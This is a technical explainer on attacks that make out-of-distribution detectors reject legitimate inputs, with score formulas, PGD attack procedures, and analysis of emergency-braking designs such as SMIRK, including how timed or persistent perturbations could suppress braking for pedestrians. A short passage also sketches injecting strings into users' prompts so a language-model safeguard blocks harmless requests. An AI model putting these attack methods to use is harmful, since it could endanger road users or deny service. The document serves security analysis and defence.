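# Attacks that make out-of-distribution detectors reject legitimate inputs

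## How an out-of-distribution detector decides, and how it can be made to reject a legitimate input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a component of a machine-learning system that rejects inputs unlike the model's training data. The detector gives each input a score, and a classifier assigns it a label. If the score is high enough, the system uses the label. Otherwise, it rejects the input and follows whatever fallback its designers chose.

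A classifier needs an out-of-distribution detector because it assigns every input to one of its known classes. A model for 43 kinds of traffic sign computes a score for each kind and returns the one with the highest score. It has no output for "none of these", so it also labels a photograph of a mailbox as a traffic sign, occasionally with high confidence. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scene without any sign that a model labels "speed limit 100". The detector is meant to block that label before the car acts on it.

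But the detector can also be attacked. It usually computes its score from the same neural network, and small deliberate changes to the pixels can change that score a lot. An attacker can lower the score of an ordinary stop sign so that the system discards it, even though a person would notice nothing odd about the sign.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector usually computes a score S(x) for an input x and accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold; otherwise it rejects x (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*). Detectors differ mainly in the score they use. Most of the common scores start from the logits, the raw numbers zᵢ(x) that the network computes, one for each class i.

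The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)), and the score is the largest of them:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

This works to the extent that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean confidence of 0.99 on ordinary test images and 0.53 on unmodified OOD images. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks.

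ODIN refines MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, and it nudges the input before scoring it:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x′; T), where x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score, and η is the size of the nudge. The nudge helps because it tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs, which widens the gap between the two groups. Chen and colleagues use T = 1000 and, for CIFAR-10, η = 0.0014 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

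The energy score drops the normalisation and adds up the exponentials of all the logits:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

(Strictly, this is the negative of the energy; the sign makes a high score mean "looks in-distribution".)

The Mahalanobis score looks inside the network instead of at its output. Let h(x) be the activations of a hidden layer, μᵢ their average over the training images of class i, and C the covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is then

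S(x) = maxᵢ −(h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, after a correction for how widely the training data spread in each direction. The full detector computes this at several layers, adds a nudge like ODIN's, and combines the results with a logistic regression.

These formulas matter to an attacker because a change that lowers one score can leave another unchanged. For example, a classifier with three classes and logits 6, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 6.01. Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers the energy score to 1.01 but does not change the MSP. Setting all three logits to 4.91 instead lowers the MSP to one third, the lowest value possible with three classes, but leaves the energy score at 6.01. Withstanding an attack aimed at a different score is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

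The threshold τ also comes from data. Engineers commonly score a held-out set of clean legitimate inputs and set τ at the fifth percentile, so that 95% of the set passes and 5% is rejected even without an attack. Chen and colleagues use 10,000 traffic-sign photographs as their in-distribution test set; a threshold at exactly the fifth percentile rejects the 500 with the lowest scores. Other photographs score just above the threshold, and a slight change would get them rejected too. In service the share rejected could well be higher than 5%, since fog or a dirty lens may lower the scores of real signs in ways the held-out set does not reflect. A lower τ reduces false rejections, but the system then accepts more OOD inputs.

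### What the usual metrics count

Most papers report two metrics. The false-positive rate (FPR) at 95% true-positive rate (TPR), where "positive" means in-distribution, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold and is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scoring gives 50%. Under attack, a detector's AUROC can fall below 50%, which means that OOD inputs usually score higher than legitimate ones.

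With MSP on CIFAR-10 and no attack, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR of 51.67%, averaged over six OOD datasets. At a threshold that rejected 5% of legitimate images, the detector still accepted about half of the OOD ones. Outlier exposure reduced the FPR to 4.47%. It adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and penalises the network for giving them anything other than equal probability for every class. It changes the network and not the score, so engineers can combine it with MSP or ODIN.

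Neither FPR at 95% TPR nor AUROC directly measures how many legitimate inputs an attack causes a detector to reject. FPR at 95% TPR is a rate of wrong acceptances. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged, even though a fixed threshold would reject far more legitimate inputs. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in the opposite direction. When attacks raised the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images, the median score rose above the 99th percentile of the clean scores, but the AUROC stayed largely the same. For someone who runs a real system, a more useful measure is the share of legitimate inputs rejected at the threshold in use, compared with the about 5% that the detector rejects without an attack.

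Enevoldsen and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" in their paper is a false rejection. Chen and colleagues use the term for a false acceptance.

### Two directions of attack

An attacker can push the score either way. A false-rejection attack starts from an in-distribution input x and looks for a small change δ that makes the score as low as possible. In Stoica and colleagues' notation, with ε for the largest change allowed:

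δ = arg min S(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A false-acceptance attack starts from an OOD input and maximises the same quantity. Stoica and colleagues call the two attacks PGD-min and PGD-max, after the search method they use, and Enevoldsen and colleagues call them "false novelty" and "false familiarity".

If the detector's score is the largest logit, making it accept a foreign object should be easier than making it reject a legitimate input. To get a foreign object accepted, the attacker only has to raise any one logit. To get a stop sign rejected, the attacker has to lower the logit for "stop" without letting another class take its place, which may mean lowering many logits at once. Dietterich and Guyer, whom Enevoldsen and colleagues quote, predicted that the first attack would be very easy and said only that the second might be possible. The argument is weaker for MSP, where an attacker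 can also lower the score by raising the logits of competing classes until no class stands out.

Both attacks target the detector rather than the classifier. This distinguishes them from the familiar adversarial example, a slightly altered image that makes a classifier return the wrong label. Under either attack the classifier's label may stay correct, so the system can discard an image of a stop sign even though the network still ranks "stop" first.

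Misleading the classifier does not by itself make the detector reject an image. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness step per pixel to mislead the classifier, then ran nine detectors on the results. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of these images, not far from the 5% they reject without an attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the range was 0.06% to 8%. This is probably because an attack on the label tends to make the network very confident in a wrong class (Sehwag and colleagues report a mean confidence of 1.00 for such images), and MSP and related detectors accept images that the network classifies with high confidence.

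Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples are OOD. Some earlier work on detectors counted them as OOD, which makes rejecting them correct. Chen and colleagues argue that a change too small to alter what an image shows cannot alter which distribution it belongs to. On this view, a stop sign with faint noise on it is still a stop sign, and a detector that rejects it has made an error. The idea of a false-rejection attack depends on this view, which seems right for a system that has to act on the sign, though it does not settle how much change is too much.

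### Budget, search and access

The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. Most papers limit the change to each pixel separately, written as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change. Pixels in an 8-bit image take values from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1/255 allows one brightness step per pixel, up or down. Some attacks instead limit the overall length of the change (the L2 norm), which permits larger changes to a few pixels. Both limits are convenient stand-ins for the requirement that a person would still call the image the same thing, because a computer can check them.

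Within the budget, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a false rejection it repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ S(xₜ)))

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to lower the score, and α is the size of the step. "Clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. To cause a false acceptance instead, the attacker changes the minus sign to a plus. Chen and colleagues take 10 steps from a random starting point, while Sehwag and colleagues take between 100 and 1,000 steps. The single-step version is called the fast gradient sign method.

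PGD can miss harmful changes, so the damage it finds is only a lower bound. A detector that resists PGD may still fail against a better search. Proof is needed to rule out every harmful change within the budget.

How an attacker gets the gradient depends on their access. A white-box attacker has the network and knows every defence around it; Sehwag and colleagues also include access to the training and test data. In the black-box version they consider, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, and has to estimate the gradient from many queries. Papers also use "gray-box" for cases in between. Chen and colleagues apply the term to their attack on ODIN because it ignores ODIN's temperature and nudge and works on the plain softmax output.

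### Where the problem came from

Researchers first studied false acceptance. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) tested OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer that can label an input "unknown". OpenMax compares an input's activations with a stored average for each class. Images crafted to imitate those averages fooled it as easily as they fooled an ordinary softmax, even when a person could recognise nothing in them.

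Two years later, Sehwag and colleagues studied such attacks systematically. They started from OOD images and searched for changes that made the classifier return a chosen label with high confidence. They did not need to attack the detectors separately, because the ones they tested accept any input the classifier is confident about. They did not study the opposite attack, which makes a detector reject an in-distribution image. In their summary of which defences work against which inputs, the entry for OOD detectors against altered in-distribution images is "N.A.".

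Chen and colleagues define detection error as the average of two worst-case rates, the share of legitimate inputs that some small change can get rejected and the share of OOD inputs that some small change can get accepted. They called the problem novel when the paper first appeared in 2020, and in the 2021 revision they claim to be the first to consider in-distribution inputs altered so that a detector rejects them.

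That claim needs a qualification, because Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, posted in the same month as the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, had already described much the same construction for a different kind of detector. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it; a large rebuilding error marks the input as abnormal. They use PGD to find, within a budget, the change to a normal image that moves its compressed code as far as possible, and they note that the detector would very likely call the result abnormal although it looks like a normal image. They train the autoencoder on these altered images to teach it more meaningful features and so improve detection on clean inputs. They do not present the images as something an attacker might send.

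Chen and colleagues can fairly claim to have posed false rejection as a threat to classifier-based OOD detectors and to have measured it alongside false acceptance. Others also had the idea of altering a normal input until a detector rejects it. Researchers in anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition study closely related tasks under different names, and an earlier example in one of those fields would not be very surprising.

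## Tracing what a rejection does in the system

Chen and colleagues illustrate the threat with a diagram of a car's perception software. The detector rejects a slightly altered image of a stop sign, so the image never reaches the classifier and the car does not respond to the sign. The scenario is hypothetical, and they did not test their attacks on a real or simulated vehicle.

The diagram ends at the rejection, and what a car does next depends on how its engineers connected the detector to the rest of the system. If the software ignores a rejected sign, the car may drive through the junction. If the software brakes whenever the detector rejects something, the same attack makes the car stop for no visible reason. Two published designs for automatic emergency braking, both developed on simulated driving, differ in this way.

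### Two ways to connect a rejection to the brakes

SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for its purpose. SMIRK checks an object ahead of the car in several steps:

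1. A radar finds the object, and the software computes the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a standard object-detection network.
2. If the network finds a pedestrian, the part of the image around the pedestrian goes to a "safety cage". The cage's main component is an autoencoder, and the cage rejects the image if the mean squared error of the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.
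3. A rule engine applies sanity checks, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
4. If the combined confidence is high enough, the software sends a brake signal.

The cage is there to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something other than a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. It can only withhold braking, so a false rejection suppresses braking for a real pedestrian even when the radar and the network have both detected that person.

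This already happens without an attack. In an independent test on simulated images, the network alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images at distances up to 50 metres (0.18%). With the cage switched on, the number rose to 2,927 (3.2%). In the additional 2,762 images, the network had found the pedestrian but the cage rejected the detection. About 92% of these images showed the only adult man in the test set, a construction worker. The autoencoder had learned from three other figures, in casual and business clothes, so it probably reconstructed his work clothes badly. Clothes cannot be the whole explanation, because a businesswoman who was also absent from the training data accounted for only 13 of the additional misses.

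The cage also reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid that the testers put on the road. SMIRK's engineers could not simply remove the cage, because SMIRK would then exceed its own limit on false detections. The cage added nine misses for each false detection it removed, but the ratio would be very different on an ordinary road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. SMIRK's requirements allow the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. An attack that made the cage reject roughly another 4% of the images of those pedestrians would break that requirement.

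*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) pairs a YOLO network that looks for vehicles and pedestrians with a separate OOD detector that checks the same image. The car brakes if the network finds an obstacle or the detector flags the image. Flagged images trigger braking because the OOD images in the case study show heavy rain, in which the network may well overlook an obstacle. A false rejection therefore causes needless braking on a clear road, but does no harm if there is an obstacle ahead, because the car should brake anyway.

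### How serious each error is

Borg and colleagues rated SMIRK's two hazards at a workshop. They gave a missed pedestrian very high severity, with a high risk of death, but also high controllability, because the driver can still brake. They gave ghost braking high severity, since it can also kill, and very low controllability, because the driver cannot counteract it.

Rating a missed pedestrian as highly controllable assumes an attentive driver. That is reasonable for SMIRK, which only assists a driver, but not for a car that drives itself, where a missed pedestrian would be the more severe hazard and nobody on board would be ready to correct it. Anyone who reuses SMIRK's ratings for a more automated system should redo the controllability rating first.

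Yuhas and Easwaran put numbers on the two errors. They define risk as a sum over hazardous events Eᵢ, where P is the probability of an event and S its severity:

R = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · S(Eᵢ)

They rate a failure to brake as severity 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking as severity 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The sum does not include controllability.

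To find the probabilities they use fault-tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back to the events that must occur for it to happen. In their design:

- The car fails to brake if there is a hazard AND the network does not detect it AND the OOD detector raises no flag.
- The car brakes needlessly if there is no hazard AND (the network detects one anyway OR the OOD detector raises a flag).

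Either component can also fail by not finishing in time, and the car then acts as though that component had found nothing. Braking in response to a correct flag also counts as needless if the road is empty.

SMIRK reverses this logic. The car fails to brake if the network misses the pedestrian or the cage rejects the image. It brakes needlessly only if the network makes a false detection and the cage accepts it. An attacker who wants to prevent braking can therefore target whichever component is easier to mislead, but would have to mislead both in Yuhas and Easwaran's design.

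Adding the OOD detector reduced the lowest risk that Yuhas and Easwaran could achieve from 0.6337 to 0.2104, at four frames a second. They describe this as a reduction of up to 42.3%, which matches the absolute difference (0.4233), but the relative reduction is about 67%. Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking. Since needless braking has a severity of 1, its probability must be above 10% per frame, although in many of these frames the detector may be correctly flagging heavy rain on an empty road. A false-rejection attack would cause more needless braking, which is already the largest source of the remaining risk.

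### What an attack does to a single frame

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let m be the probability that the network misses a pedestrian, f the probability that it detects one on a clear road, and r the probability that the OOD detector falsely rejects the image. SMIRK's requirements set limits of 7% for misses and 0.1% for false detections per image, and these serve here as m and f for both designs. The values of r are invented: 5% without an attack and 90% under attack. If the network and the OOD detector make errors independently, then

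P(no braking | pedestrian, SMIRK) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

P(braking | clear road, Yuhas and Easwaran) = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − r)

In SMIRK, the attack raises missed braking from about 12% of frames to 91% and makes needless braking rarer. In Yuhas and Easwaran's design, it raises needless braking from about 5% to 90% and makes missed braking rarer.

| Design and error | r = 5% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK: no braking for a pedestrian | 12% | 91% |
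| SMIRK: braking on a clear road | 0.095% | 0.01% |
| Yuhas and Easwaran: no braking for a pedestrian | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Yuhas and Easwaran: braking on a clear road | 5.1% | 90% |

The assumption that the two components err independently matters little here, far less than the estimate of r. However their errors are related, the probability of missed braking in SMIRK is at least the larger of m and r and at most their sum. At r = 90%, that range is 90% to 97%.

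Based on the table, a threshold that rejects 5% of legitimate inputs also seems unusable if every flag triggers the brakes. At ten frames a second, the car would brake needlessly about once every two seconds. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate too high for automated driving, and even that would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds. A real system of this kind would need a much lower threshold or have to combine several frames before acting. With a lower threshold, the attacker would also have to push the score further down.

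The risk sum can mislead when applied to an attack, because it averages over all driving, while an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose that 1% of all frames contain a pedestrian, which is another invented figure. With the severities of 3 and 1, an attack on every frame raises the risk from 0.0044 to 0.027 in SMIRK and from 0.052 to 0.89 in Yuhas and Easwaran's design. The second increase is much larger, but to reach 0.89 the attacker would have to alter almost every image of a clear road, whereas in SMIRK the attacker only has to alter the 1% of frames that contain a pedestrian. For a security assessment, it seems better to ask how likely a failure is once the attacker has altered a particular sign or pedestrian, and how bad that failure would be at that place.

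### What happens over a whole approach

A car photographs a sign or a pedestrian many times as it approaches. SMIRK must process at least 10 frames a second and starts checking when a collision is 4 seconds away, which gives about 40 frames. If each frame has an independent 90% chance of a false rejection, the chance that the cage rejects all 40 is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%

If the network also misses 7% of pedestrians, the chance that no frame leads to braking is 2.0%. If one accepted frame is enough to start braking, the repeated frames nearly cancel the attack's effect under these assumptions.

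The accepted frame also has to come early enough for the car to stop. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car 4 seconds from a collision is 78 metres from the pedestrian. It needs about 24 metres to stop if it decelerates at 8 m/s², a plausible value for a dry road, so braking must begin within about 2.8 seconds. The chance that the cage rejects all 28 frames up to that point is about 5%. In those cases the car may still slow down before it hits the pedestrian.

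The more serious problem is the assumption that frames are independent. If someone has stuck a pattern onto a stop sign, the same pattern appears in every frame. Successive frames differ only slightly in distance, angle and light, so a change that pushes the score well below the threshold in one frame will probably do so in the next. Suppose that the ten frames within each second are either all accepted or all rejected. The car then has 4 independent chances to accept the sign instead of 40, and the probability that every frame is rejected is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If all 40 frames are accepted or rejected together, the probability is 90%. In that case, 90% is the share of altered signs on which the attack works, not the share of frames rejected during one approach.

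Yuhas and Easwaran assume independence over time in their risk model but acknowledge that this assumption would not hold in a practical system. The car's actions affect what the camera sees next, and the conditions that make an image OOD rarely change between consecutive frames.

Real frames probably lie somewhere between the two extremes. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that printed changes to stop signs mostly lost their effect as the camera moved further away, and that the viewing angle could matter too. It concludes that such changes might not be a concern for self-driving cars in many real circumstances. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024) claims that a pattern placed beside the sign, instead of on it, has a continuous effect under real-world conditions. Both papers attack object detectors, not OOD detectors, so they provide evidence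 about how long a physical change keeps working but not about how easily it would cause a false rejection.

SMIRK has a rule that makes even a short-lived effect dangerous. Borg and colleagues call it "once an anomaly, always an anomaly": after the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as anomalous for good, whatever later frames contain. They justify the rule by the restricted setting, in which only one object ever appears at a time. The car therefore does not get 40 chances. In the first frame in which the network finds the pedestrian, the cage either accepts the image, and braking begins, or rejects it, and the pedestrian stays rejected. With a 90% rejection rate, the chance of failure is about 90% even if the frames are completely independent. (This assumes that braking continues once it has begun. If a later rejection could release the brakes, the chance would be higher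 still.)

The attacker's altered image then has to work only at the distance where the 4-second check starts, so the finding that printed changes fail at most distances gives little reassurance. The cage stops checking objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable, but a pedestrian it rejected earlier remains rejected.

SMIRK's test results indicate that false rejections cluster even without an attack. With the cage on, the system missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of all five-frame windows would contain two or more, but Borg and colleagues counted 2.3%. Part of the excess must come from the construction worker, who accounts for most of the misses. The rule about anomalies may also have contributed if it was active in that test.

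Many perception systems wait for several frames to agree before they act, which filters out isolated errors. When the agreement must be among accepted frames, false-rejection attacks become easier. Suppose a car brakes only after three accepted frames in a row. If each frame independently has a 90% chance of being rejected, such a run occurs within 40 frames only about 3% of the time, so the car fails to brake in about 97% of approaches, compared with 1.5% if one accepted frame is enough. An attacker who can time the rejections can prevent any run of three by rejecting every third frame, or 13 of the 40.

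Requiring agreement before a rejection has the opposite effect. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed such a monitor for a simulated emergency-braking system that runs at 20 frames a second. For each frame i, the monitor computes a p-value pᵢ, the share of held-out ordinary images that look at least as unusual as the new one. One version then combines the last N frames into a single quantity:

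M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ u · pᵢ^(u−1) du

Here u is the variable of integration. M becomes large when many p-values are small, and the monitor raises an alarm when the logarithm of M exceeds a threshold. With N = 10 and a threshold of 14, the monitor raised no false alarms in 108 ordinary runs and detected heavy rain in all 92 runs that contained it, after an average delay of about 18 frames.

The formula protects well against a single bad frame. Nine frames with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01 give a natural logarithm of about −0.9, far below the threshold. Ten frames with p = 0.01 give about 19 and trigger the alarm. A change that works only now and then would therefore probably not trigger it, but a pattern that stays on the sign for half a second could.

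An ordinary object can cause a milder form of this effect. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs without heavy rain, a roadside speed-limit sign lowered the p-values in another version of the monitor, because its autoencoder did not reconstruct the sign accurately. The p-values recovered once the car had passed the sign. The version with the sliding window reacted less. Cai and Koutsoukos intend an alarm to hand control to a different controller or a person, so the harm from a false alarm would depend on how well that works.

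### Whether anyone has attacked such a monitor

Borg and colleagues gave security low priority in SMIRK. They followed ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its perception or other functions fall short. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, so the safety case leaves them out. SMIRK's low miss rates therefore do not show how the cage would respond to an image altered to raise its reconstruction error.

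A few searches of the preprint literature found no attack on SMIRK's safety cage. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, since a company that tested a similar component would have little reason to publish the result. There is no obvious technical obstacle to such an attack, since Salehi and colleagues ran PGD against an autoencoder in 2020.

Researchers have instead used OOD detectors as alarms against other attacks. *AD$^2$* (2026) investigates whether a detector can recognise attacked driving images as OOD without having learned what the attacks look like. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on black lines painted on a simulated road, which can steer a self-driving car off course. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the lines caused a crash in only 69 of them. In the other 36, any intervention the alarm triggered would have been unnecessary.

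This kind of alarm works against an attacker who wants the car to accept a false picture of the road, but not against one who wants a rejection, because that attacker is trying to set it off. Cai and Koutsoukos call for research into attacks that mislead the controller and the OOD detector together. In their setting, that means painting lines that steer the car off the road without triggering the detector, which is harder than triggering it on purpose.

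## Deciding what the attacker can do and which inputs must still be accepted

Before engineers test a detector, they must decide what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change and which altered inputs the system must still accept. These choices can determine the result. A detector that withstands a change of one brightness step per pixel may still reject a stop sign with a sticker on it, which is a failure only if the engineers required the system to accept such signs.

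### What the attacker wants

To suppress a needed action, such as stopping at a sign, an attacker only has to make the detector reject one object in one place. The average rejection rate over a test set is a poor guide to this risk because the attacker can examine many signs and pick one that the detector barely accepts.

Other attackers may want to stop the whole service. If a car brakes whenever its detector flags an image, frequent false rejections make the car useless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives a milder example, in which a self-driving system rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign and needs a person to adjust the speed. If every rejected input goes to a human reviewer, an attacker can also try to overload the reviewers.

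An attacker may use false rejections to get rid of the detector. If it keeps rejecting images that look normal, its operators may conclude that it is faulty and lower the threshold or switch it off, which lets the attacker send the OOD inputs it would have stopped. SMIRK's safety cage blocks most false detections, so an attacker who wanted to cause ghost braking would gain a lot if the operators switched it off. Invisible changes matter most for this aim, because operators who see a sticker on a sign will blame a vandal and keep the detector. An attacker who only wants a car to miss one sign may not care if investigators later find the sticker.

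These attacks mainly target availability, meaning that a system does its job when someone needs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, and for predictive systems it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. A false-rejection attack seems to fit availability by its goal and evasion by its method, since the attacker alters an input to a finished model, not the training data. It can also violate integrity, because a detector that rejects a stop sign has given a wrong answer, and an attacker who gets a detector switched off is probably preparing to cause more wrong answers. A security team that thinks of evasion only as a way to get wrong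 labels could forget to test for false rejections.

Attackers can also try to make the filters around language models reject legitimate inputs. Many chat services run a safeguard, often a second model, that blocks requests it classes as harmful. An attacker who can insert a short string into someone else's request, perhaps through a shared prompt template or a document the user pastes in, could try to make the safeguard block harmless requests. Text has no brightness steps, so a tester would need a different budget, such as the number of characters added.

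### What the attacker can reach

Chen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. This is a sensible default for a test even if the manufacturer keeps the model secret, because an attacker can train a similar network and compute a change that misleads it, and such changes often mislead other networks too.

What the attacker can alter matters at least as much. The pixel budget assumes that the attacker can adjust each pixel after the camera has recorded it. In a car, an attacker who can do this has already broken into the camera feed and could blank the image or replay an old one without computing a gradient.

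Pixel attacks are more realistic where inputs arrive as files, but people who send files usually want the system to accept them. To cause a false rejection, an attacker must therefore either have access to other people's files, for instance at a service that resizes images before the detector scores them, or gain from having their own file rejected. A driver would gain if a toll system discarded a photograph of their number plate, but they would have to alter the plate rather than the file.

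For most camera systems, the attacker to worry about is therefore someone who changes an object in the scene. This attacker has less control over individual pixels, since distance, angle and light all affect the image, but their changes don't have to stay within one brightness step.

### Whether an altered image is still legitimate

Chen and colleagues define the allowed changes by meaning. For an input x, they write Ω(x) for the set of changes δ such that x + δ has the same meaning as x. In their view, such a change also leaves membership unchanged. A computer cannot check meaning, so in their experiments they replace Ω(x) with a set that it can check:

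B(x, ε) = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ is a valid image}

"Valid" means that every pixel stays within the normal range. The two sets overlap but are not the same. At ε = 1/255, every change in B preserves the meaning of practically any photograph. At a very large ε, B contains changes that erase the sign. At any small ε, B leaves out many changes that belong to Ω, such as a shadow across the sign or a slight rotation.

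Whether an altered image that keeps its meaning is still in-distribution depends on how one defines OOD. Chen and colleagues assume that OOD inputs come from a distribution whose labels do not overlap with the known classes, so a mailbox is OOD because "mailbox" is not a kind of traffic sign. Their conclusion follows almost directly from this definition, since a change that keeps the label cannot move an image out of the known classes. Someone who defines OOD by probability can reasonably disagree. A camera would almost never produce a stop sign with exactly the noise pattern an attacker has computed, so by that standard the altered image is very unusual even though it still shows a stop sign.

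Several researchers have used OOD scores to catch altered images, which fits the second definition better. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, trained a network to predict several vectors representing each class name and treated an input as OOD if the predicted vectors were too short. They then applied this test to images they had altered to mislead a different network, and counted each detection as a success. They wrote that it was not clear whether such images can count as OOD.

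Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that treating altered in-distribution images as OOD causes many needless alarms. Like Chen and colleagues, they want a detector to distinguish these images from OOD ones.

Chen and colleagues tried to support their position by testing nine detectors on images altered to mislead the classifier. The detectors rejected between 0.06% (MSP on CIFAR-100) and 13.0% (outlier exposure with ODIN on CIFAR-10) of the images. The researchers conclude that such images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD data.

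This result does not settle the dispute, because it shows how the detectors treat the altered images, not whether those images belong to the training distribution. The same paper shows that small changes can badly mislead most of these detectors. MSP's result on CIFAR-100 is especially hard to read as a measure of membership, since MSP rejects about 6 in 10,000 altered images, compared with 500 in 10,000 clean ones. If the rejection rate measured closeness to the training data, the altered images would be closer to it than real test images are. A more likely explanation is that attacks on the label tend to produce high confidence. Someone on the other side of the dispute could also cite the 13.0% rate, which is more than twice the rate for clean images.

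For a working system, it seems more useful to ask which outcome its engineers want. The best outcome is for the system to accept an altered stop sign and label it "stop". If the classifier would label it "speed limit 100" instead, rejecting the image is usually better than acting on that label. So rejecting the same image can be right or wrong, depending on whether the classifier would have labelled it correctly. A detector that rejected every altered image would avoid the wrong labels, but anyone able to alter a sign could then get it rejected.

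### Putting a price on a rejection

Jiefeng Chen and three of his co-authors from the 2020 paper later took a middle position in their work with Raghuram. They study classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it, and criticise earlier studies for not penalising such a classifier when it rejects an altered image. Their example is CCAT, a defence that trains a network to be less confident on altered images and rejects inputs with low confidence.

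On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, CCAT scored 75.50% on a metric that counts rejecting an altered image as a success. But for 99.30% of the test images, the researchers found a change of at most 0.02, about five brightness steps, that made CCAT reject the image. The standard metric counts these rejections as successes for CCAT, even though they are false rejections caused by the attack.

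Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore charge a price ℓ(r) for rejecting an image that the attacker has changed by r. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, and the price never rises as r grows. They use two forms:

- Step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
- Ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where a larger t makes the price fall faster.

With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting an image after a change of 1/255 gives a loss of 0.77, and rejecting it after a change of 4/255 gives a loss of 0.25. For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss, either an accepted wrong label (a loss of 1) or a rejection (a loss of ℓ(r)). The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

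The price changes the ranking of defences considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT had a loss of 0.723 when only the rejection of clean images cost anything. When rejections after changes of up to 0.4/255 also cost 1, its loss rose to 1.000, the maximum. (A change of less than half a brightness step would vanish when someone saved the image as an ordinary 8-bit file. An attacker with a full brightness step has more room, though, and would probably do about as well.)

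The researchers' own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short PGD search around each input and rejects the input if the label changes. In the same test, its loss was 0.429 at both penalties, compared with about 0.500 for the best of the other defences.

The total robust loss can still leave out false rejections, because it counts only the worst outcome for each image. To get a wrong label accepted under CPR, an attacker has to move the image across the boundary between two classes, and CPR is designed to reject images close to that boundary. An attacker who can get an image mislabelled can therefore usually get it rejected too, by stopping earlier. The total does not include this possible rejection, because the image already counts as a full loss. If rejection is the dangerous outcome, rejections need to be counted separately, even when the total is low.

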